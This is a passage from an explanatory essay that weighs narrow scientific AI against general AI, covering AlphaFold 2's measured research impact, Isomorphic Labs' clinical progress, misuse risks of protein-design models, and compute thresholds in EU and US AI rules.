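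"Almost everyone" is too generous, because about 60 million people die every year. If AGI ended all deaths the day it arrived, waiting ten years for it would mean 600 million deaths, about 7% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, waiting would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about seven percentage points. AGI would presumably prevent only some deaths, so a smaller reduction would be enough. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. Someone who thinks it is 1%, or that waiting would hardly change it, could reasonably side with Barnett. His disagreement with Aguirre is therefore at least as much about the size of the risk as about the value of AlphaFold.

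### What AlphaFold 2 has changed in research

The best measurements of AlphaFold 2's effect on science come from *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study by the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group. The study traced research that cited the three main AlphaFold 2 papers, directly or through other papers, as far as patents and clinical articles. It compared this research with ordinary structural biology and with research that built on other recent advances in the field, some of which used AI. For individual scientists, it matched people whose earlier careers were similar.

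Scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45–49% more experimentally measured protein structures than the baseline, and these tended to be less like known structures. AlphaFold 2 therefore seems to have encouraged experiments instead of replacing them. The same scientists published only 2.5% more papers, but papers that built on AlphaFold 2 received about 29% more citations.

The medical results are mixed. Clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite a paper linked to AlphaFold 2 as a baseline paper. But Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found no significant increase in clinical citations for the scientists or laboratories that adopted AlphaFold 2. By March 2025 they could find only 267 clinical publications with a direct link to it.

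On many of these measures, other recent advances in structural biology had similar effects. AlphaFold 2 looks like an excellent new instrument that removed one bottleneck, roughly as Barnett's argument would predict. The study may overstate AlphaFold 2's influence, because scientists who adopt new tools early may be more productive anyway, and citing AlphaFold is not the same as using it. Google DeepMind also supported the study, though the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods and conclusions. On the other hand, four years is too short for most discoveries in biology to reach patients. The study also does not cover the other half of Barnett's comparison, because nobody has measured how agents able to replace workers in many jobs would affect health.

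### The clinical record so far

New drugs would be more direct evidence of a benefit to health. Isomorphic Labs had not given any of its own drugs to a human by August 2026, and later news suggests further delay. In January Hassabis expected the first trials to begin by the end of the year. In November he declined to give a new date and said there would be more to announce in 2027, according to NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round*.

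Reports disagree about how far Isomorphic Labs has got. NDTV reports that its first cancer programme is near preclinical studies, the laboratory and animal tests that come before human trials. A mid-2026 profile in The Pharma Letter says that several candidates were already in the safety studies needed for permission to start a trial. The funding announcement doesn't settle the question because, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) notes, the announcement gives no data, does not name the first candidate and sets no date for human dosing.

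Investors do not seem worried. Jensen (2026) reports in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* that Isomorphic's two funding rounds in 2026 were the biotech sector's largest of the year. Isomorphic's partners Eli Lilly and Novartis have risked much less. They paid a combined $82.5 million upfront and will pay up to $2.9 billion more only if the work reaches agreed milestones. Insilico Medicine has an AI-discovered drug in a late-stage trial in China, but no regulator has yet approved a drug designed by AI.

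Isomorphic is only five years old, and new drugs often take that long to reach a first human trial. Its record therefore shows that accurate structure prediction hasn't made drug development fast, but it doesn't show that the company has failed. It also provides little evidence that general agents would be much faster. They couldn't shorten the years a trial must spend following patients, though they might speed up other work, such as recruiting patients and preparing applications to regulators.

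### Misuse of narrow biological models

Specialised systems may be a safer substitute for general AI but still bring their own dangers. A model that can design proteins for medicine might also help someone design harmful ones. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink, who also led the papers on differential technology development, argued that language models could allow more people to cause harm by making existing knowledge easier to use, while specialised design tools could increase the harm that experts are able to cause.

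Aguirre's account of the danger's source does not cover this case well, because a narrow model can be harmful without autonomy if a person supplies the goal. He acknowledges that tools, such as chainsaws, can be dangerous. He wants strong restrictions on which powerful tools developers may release openly, because users can usually remove the safeguards from a model whose parameters are public.

Developers can also leave the most dangerous data out of training. The Arc Institute, for example, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from Evo 2's training data. Most users lose little from this, but anyone who has the model's parameters and the missing data could train the model on that data. Keeping the parameters private and checking who uses the model would prevent this, but it would also prevent much useful research, such as experiments that retrain a model to see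 which of its parts are necessary.

Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their customers and the sequences they order. This works whether a narrow model, a general one or a person produced the design, although screening may miss a harmful sequence that does not resemble any known one. The objection is a good reason for specific rules on dangerous biology but a weaker one for giving up on narrow systems, because someone still has to make and test the design, and general agents could help with those steps as well as with the design itself.

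### Could a compute limit tell the two kinds apart?

Rules need a way to distinguish narrow systems from general ones, and training compute is attractive because regulators can measure it. Developers don't always publish a total, but anyone can estimate it from the hardware:

$$\text{FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{top speed} \times \text{time} \times \text{share of top speed achieved}.$$

AlphaFold 2 trained for eleven days, or about 950,000 seconds, on 128 chip cores that could each perform about 6.2 × 10¹³ operations per second. If the cores averaged 40% of their top speed, which is typical of large training runs, the total was about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The same method gives about 9 × 10²¹ for GraphCast. ESM3's developers report 1.07 × 10²⁴. For language models, Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴, and Meta reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released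 in 2024.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models have extra duties, such as testing for serious dangers. The US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The table shows how these rules and the draft agreement would treat a new training run of each size.

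| System | Training FLOP | Presumed systemic risk in the EU | Reportable under the 2023 US order | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10²¹ | No | No | No approval needed |
| GraphCast | 9 × 10²¹ | No | No | Just under the approval threshold |
| ESM Cambrian, 6 billion parameters | 2.4 × 10²³ | No | Yes | Approval needed |
| ESM3 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes | Banned without a carve-out |
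| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Banned |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | Banned |

Training compute clearly separates the most specialised systems from the most general ones. Llama 3.1 took more than 10,000 times as much as AlphaFold 2. Even the draft agreement would let anyone run up to 16 NVIDIA H100 chips without monitoring. Running at 40% of their top speed, 16 of these chips could retrain AlphaFold 2 in under six days and GraphCast in about 16 days, but ESM3 would take more than five years.

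A compute limit does not clearly separate large biological models from general ones. ESM3 is slightly above the draft agreement's ban, and DeepSeek-R1 used only about four times as much compute, so no limit could allow the first and ban the second with a comfortable margin on both sides. The US order instead set a lower threshold for biological models, which was meant to cover those that someone might misuse. ESM3 was therefore reportable, while a language model trained with 35 times as much compute was not. A developer might have avoided the lower threshold by adding enough ordinary text that biological sequences no longer made up most of the training data. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-4b micro already combine text and biological sequences.

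A test based on both training compute and what a model produces works better than one based on compute alone. In guidelines from 2025, the European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3, a protein model, exceeds the compute threshold but doesn't meet the output condition. This test separates protein models from language models fairly well, though it doesn't cover agency or biological misuse.

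Any fixed compute limit also becomes less strict as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, developers could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 with less than 10²⁴ FLOP after about 15 months. To keep that capability out of reach, regulators would have to lower the limit to about 10²² FLOP within four years, which is nearly as low as the compute used to train GraphCast. Scher and colleagues want to ban research on better general methods partly to avoid this. If the ban failed, regulators would have to rely increasingly on the carve-outs to protect scientific models.
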